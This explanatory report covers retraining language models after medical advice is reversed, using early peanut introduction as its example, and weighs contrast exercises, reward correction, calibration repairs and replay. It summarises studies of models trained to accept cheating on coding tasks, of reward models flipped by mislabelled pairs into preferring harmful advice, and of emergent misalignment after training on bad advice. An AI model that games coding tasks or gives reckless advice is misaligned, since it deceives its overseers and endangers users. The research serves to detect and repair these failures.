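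A model's statements about its new belief can also mislead. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used synthetic documents to change how a model regarded a kind of cheating on coding tasks. The model described the cheating in the new way, even when challenged, but later training affected its behaviour as if the old association were still there. Documents that created a new association worked as intended, but a reversal is harder because it has to override an existing one. The developer should therefore repeat the four tests after any later training, in case the old advice returns.

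Overriding a learned fact can also damage a model's other knowledge more than adding a new fact does. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, taught models 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. When the later facts were new, the models kept most of the original ones. When the later facts contradicted what the models had learned, recall of unrelated facts also dropped sharply. This held for ordinary fine-tuning and for LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on. The models were GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small and old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

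The paper suggests keeping both views with their dates, as people do when they remember that Pluto was once called a planet. For example, the model could learn that American paediatricians advised avoiding peanut in 2000 and that US guidelines have advised introducing it early since 2017. This adds to what the model already learned without contradicting it. Whether it spares unrelated facts is an open question. Current models are also poor at working out which advice applied in which year, so the developer would need to check that the model gives the new advice when a parent mentions no date.

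### Training on contrasts between old and new

A model can also learn from exercises in which the outdated answer is one of the options. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, built such exercises from US cancer guidelines. They showed the small model Qwen3-4B each current recommendation and asked whether it was correct. When the model rejected one, they recorded the answer it gave instead and its explanation of the difference. The "outdated" answer in each exercise is therefore the model's own, which may not match any past guideline.

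They then turned the same material, covering 2,530 patient descriptions, into four kinds of exercise: short answers, fill-in-the-blank, multiple selection and extended matching, in which several patients share one list of options. For peanuts, the patients might be a five-month-old with severe eczema, a two-year-old who reacted to peanut butter and a one-year-old whose father wants to give him whole nuts. The options might be to test for allergy and then introduce peanut, to avoid peanut and see an allergist, to offer it only in a form that can't cause choking, and to wait until age three. The last option suits none of them. An exercise like this teaches both the new recommendation and its limits.

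The main test, SEER-Bench, asks the model to work out the stage of 1,992 real cancer cases. The team also ran HealthBench Professional to see whether general medical answers had suffered, and tried retrieval and editing on the same model:

| Update to Qwen3-4B | Cancer cases staged correctly | HealthBench Professional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 0.263 |
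| Short answers | 62.7% | 0.253 |
| Multiple selection | 61.7% | 0.243 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 61.5% | 0.237 |
| Retrieval, basic | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Retrieval, CARE | 60.0% | 0.195 |
| Editing, RECIPE | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Editing, AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 0.087 |

Extended matching did best on both tests. It was also the best of the four formats on larger and smaller versions of the model and on Llama 3.1 8B. The share of cases with both a correct stage and a sound rationale rose from 50.7 to 59.6 percent. The editing methods cut the general score by more than half. Retrieval also lowered it, perhaps because extra text easily disrupts a model this small.

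The experiment also tested rules that had been changed back to an earlier version. Accuracy on these rose from 56 to 62 percent with extended matching, but there were only about 50 cases, so the gain is just three more correct answers.

An older benchmark, MedGUIDE, would have led a developer to reject the best update. Only 43.8 percent of its questions on the most common type of lung cancer still agree with current guidelines. Every updated model scored below the original on these questions, and the model updated with extended matching fell from 32.7 to 23.2 percent. On the benchmark's liver cancer questions, 92 percent of which are still current, the same model rose from 63.1 to 82.1 percent. A developer has to correct the benchmark's answer key before using it to judge a retrained model.

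These accuracies and rubric scores don't measure how the model's confidence changed. Confidence needs checking because a model trained only on exercises whose established answer turns out to be wrong may learn that established answers are usually wrong. Including exercises in which the old recommendation is still correct would at least prevent the model from scoring well by always choosing the newer-sounding option.

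### Correcting the reward and repeating preference training

None of these methods changes the reward. If the rubric still gives 7 points for delaying peanuts, the next round of training will bring the old advice back. The developer has to rewrite that rubric item, or relabel the answer pairs used to train the reward model, and then train the AI model against the corrected score.

The correction may have little effect if training starts from the existing model, because training only multiplies the model's starting odds by e^(d/λ), and those odds may be extreme. In the earlier example, a two-to-one vote led to odds of 1,024 to 1 for the majority's answer when λ, the penalty weight, was 0.1. Suppose that answer was to avoid peanut, and the corrected reward model now gives early feeding a lead of ln 4, or 1.39, which corresponds to 80 percent confidence. With λ = 1, training divides the odds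 by four, and the model still recommends avoidance 256 times as often as early feeding. With λ = 0.1, training divides them by 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the model recommends early feeding 1,024 times as often as avoidance. Neither setting produces the four-to-one odds for early feeding that 80 percent confidence implies.

Reinforcement learning rewards only the answers a model writes. At odds of 1,024 to 1 against the new advice, a set of four attempts will include it about once in 250 questions. The developer therefore needs to teach the new answer first, with contrasts or documents, and then reinforce it with preference training. The alternative is to go back to a copy of the model from before preference training and repeat the whole stage with corrected data. This avoids the lopsided odds but costs more, and it may slightly change the rest of the model's behaviour.

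Retraining the reward model on a handful of corrected pairs risks weakening its other judgements. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as better. They then tested it on 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice about medicine, money, law and other subjects. Before this training, the model scored the sound answer higher in every pair, by an average of 37 points. Afterwards, the average lead was 3 points, and the model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5 percent of pairs.

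With λ = 5, a lead of 37 multiplies the odds of the sound answer by about 1,600, and a lead of 3 multiplies them by 1.8. A developer who kept the old λ would get a model with a much weaker preference for sound advice on every subject. Lowering λ in proportion would undo a uniform shrinkage of the leads but would not fix the new errors. Benchmarks that count only which answer scores highest can't detect the shrinkage. It is safer to put the corrected pairs back into the full original collection, retrain the reward model from scratch, and compare its leads on questions far from the corrected subject before and after retraining.

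Preference training may also harm the language model's own calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than their base models, whatever the chat format. It attributes the difference to post-training, which usually includes preference training. Repeating preference training for every reversal could add to the damage.

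### When accuracy holds and confidence falls

Suppose a developer retrains a model on the updated peanut advice, then tests it on 1,000 questions about unrelated topics. The model still gets 80 percent right, but its average confidence has fallen from 80 to 70 percent. The retraining has made it underconfident on topics other than peanuts, which a developer who checked only accuracy would miss.

The average can hide two quite different kinds of damage. Say that the model used to be 95 percent confident on 500 easier questions and 65 percent confident on 500 harder ones, and was right at exactly those rates. After the update, its confidence might have shrunk on both groups or flattened to the same level everywhere:

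| | Before | Shrunk | Flattened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence on easier questions (95% right) | 95% | 82% | 70% |
| Confidence on harder questions (65% right) | 65% | 58% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.138 | 0.148 | 0.170 |

Both models have the same expected calibration error, but the flattened model is worse because its confidence no longer separates its safe answers from its doubtful ones. Under the illustrative values for OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, a confident answer is best when confidence is above 77 percent, so the shrunk model would still answer the easier questions plainly, while the flattened one would hedge on all 1,000.

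Fine-tuning experiments have found losses of this kind, and often larger ones. In one setting in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score by 14.7 points out of 100, compared with one to three in the example. The paper's gentler method still raised it by 9.1. Developers who correct reversals as they arise usually fine-tune a model several times in a row, and *Continual Calibration* (2026) found that the model's estimates of uncertainty can then deteriorate faster than its accuracy.

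Whether confidence appears to rise or fall after retraining can depend on how the developer measures it. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, confidence based on output probabilities tends to be too high, while confidence based on the consistency of answers tends to be too low. The scores often moved for reasons unrelated to answer quality. A developer who sees one measure fall from 80 to 70 percent should check another before concluding that the model has become distrustful.

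### What the usual repairs can and cannot do

Temperature scaling is the repair that takes the least computation, since it leaves the weights unchanged. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln( p / (1 − p) ), divides them by a single number T, and converts back. The developer chooses the T that gives the best fit on questions with known answers. For the shrunk model, T = 0.52 restores 82 percent to 95 and 58 percent to 65, which brings the Brier score back to 0.138. The flattened model gives every answer 70 percent, and the best T raises them all to 80. Expected calibration error falls to zero, but the Brier score falls only to 0.160, because rescaling can't recover the lost differences between answers.

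Using one T for every topic also causes problems when only some topics have changed. If the model is now 70 percent confident in early feeding and the evidence justifies exactly that, T = 0.52 raises its confidence to 84 percent. The temperature that corrects confidence on distant questions would therefore make the model overconfident about the one judgement that has just been reversed. Temperature scaling also can't correct a wrong answer about choking, because it never changes which answer the model ranks highest.

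*Continual Calibration* describes a related fix for systems that return a set of possible answers, using a threshold chosen so that the set contains the right answer at a target rate. The developer keeps some test questions from each earlier round of training and uses them to reset the threshold after every new round. This restores the target rate without adding training time, but a model that has become worse at ranking answers will need larger sets to reach it.

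A penalty for departing from the old model works during training and can prevent flattening instead of disguising it. The developer picks a collection of prompts, and for each one compares the old model's probabilities with the new model's:

penalty = Σ p_old · ln( p_old / p_new ), summed over the possible answers

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if nothing has changed. On an easier question in the example, it is 0.08 if confidence falls from 95 to 82 percent and 0.20 if it falls to 70 percent. An accuracy test would miss this damage because the top answer stays the same. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes its use as a simple form of distillation, in which the new model learns to copy the old one's output probabilities.

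Replay mixes old training material into the new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches. Applying the KL penalty to replayed data led to the least forgetting, and ordinary training on the same data did almost as well. Replaying text written by the old model also worked, which is useful to a developer who no longer has the original data.

Both methods preserve whatever the old model did, including its mistakes. If the old model was overconfident on distant questions, the penalty will keep the retrained model overconfident on them. If the replayed material includes the old peanut advice, or the old model writes some, replay will reinforce the advice that the rest of the training is meant to remove. The developer should filter out anything in the recommendation or consequence sets and add material about choking and existing allergies.

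Replay methods also protect only what the replayed material covers. To save effort, *Replay on Demand* (2026) replays old data only when the model's loss on it rises above the original model's. *Replay on Demand* acknowledges that this method can react only to forgetting that shows up in the available data. If that data contains no questions about paediatric emergencies, the model could lose its confidence there without triggering a replay. For the same reason, the distant test set shouldn't come from the replayed material, or it will measure only how well the model retained that material.

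### When newly correct advice resembles bad advice

A model trained on harmful examples in one area can begin to behave badly in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on equal parts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then asked it 56 open-ended questions from an earlier study of such behaviour. A judge model rated 28.5 percent of its coherent answers as misaligned, compared with less than 1 percent for the original model.

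Reward models seem even more susceptible. Puri and Prakash trained one on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which the harmful answer was marked as the better one. Before this training, it never preferred harmful advice in the 799 test pairs. Afterward, it preferred harmful advice in 88 percent of them, including most pairs about finance, law and home safety. A language model trained on the same medical pairs with DPO went from 25 to 67 percent on a similar measure. The damaged reward model lost only about five points on a standard benchmark. The clear worry is that it would corrupt a language model trained against it, but Puri and Prakash didn't test this.

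The advice in these experiments really is bad. But a model learns what good advice is from examples, and to one trained on text from before 2015, "give peanut to your baby with severe eczema" may look much like that reckless advice. Training it on thousands of newly correct recommendations that conflict with what it learned earlier might then make it reckless in general. The experiments described here don't test this hypothesis.

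There is reason to doubt it, because the harmful datasets contain thousands of examples with no redeeming explanation, while a single reversal would contribute a few dozen, and a developer can attach the trial that justifies them. But in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced broad misbehaviour by training models only on unpopular tastes in art, so the examples evidently don't have to be dangerous.

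The evidence on repair is more encouraging. Epifano took a random quarter of the bad medical examples and either deleted them or replaced each with a correct answer to the same question, and then did the same with half:

| Change to the bad examples before training | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 28.5% |
| Delete a quarter | 26.8% |
| Correct a quarter | 19.5% |
| Delete half | 26.3% |
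| Correct half | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter also raised the quality of answers to new medical questions by 17 points out of 100, compared with 4.5 for deleting them. Scores on multiple-choice medical tests barely changed. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, but correction also worked better than deletion on a second base model and with bad financial advice. The examples were harmful when written, unlike advice that has gone out of date. Still, the result suggests that developers should rewrite stale training examples rather than delete them, since deletion leaves the model with nothing to learn in their place.

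Epifano tried to repair models that had already learned the bad advice. After a short round of training on the corrected answers, the misaligned share fell to 2.4 percent. Training on correct answers to other medical questions worked equally well, at 2.5 percent, while the same amount of ordinary chat reduced it only to 14.9 percent. It is unknown whether the repair would last through further training. Tagade and colleagues also reversed the problem in three larger models with correct medical or financial advice. But giving the models that advice before the harmful training sometimes made the later misbehaviour worse. Developers who want to use sound medical examples as protection should therefore mix them in with the reversed advice or add them afterwards.

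Explaining the reversal in each training prompt may also help. When Jose and Stastny stated in the prompt that cheating was acceptable for that task, the model learned to cheat without becoming worse in other ways. Documents making the same point beforehand did not prevent those other problems. By analogy, developers training a model to recommend peanut might state in each prompt that a large trial has overturned the old advice.

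A direct test of the hypothesis would need a model whose training text ends before a few dozen known reversals. One copy would train on the new advice alone, another on the new advice with the trials that support it, and a third on the same amount of advice that never changed. Each would then answer Epifano's 56 questions. If only the first copy misbehaved, developers would know that training on the new advice alone can cause misbehaviour and that including the supporting trials is enough to prevent it.
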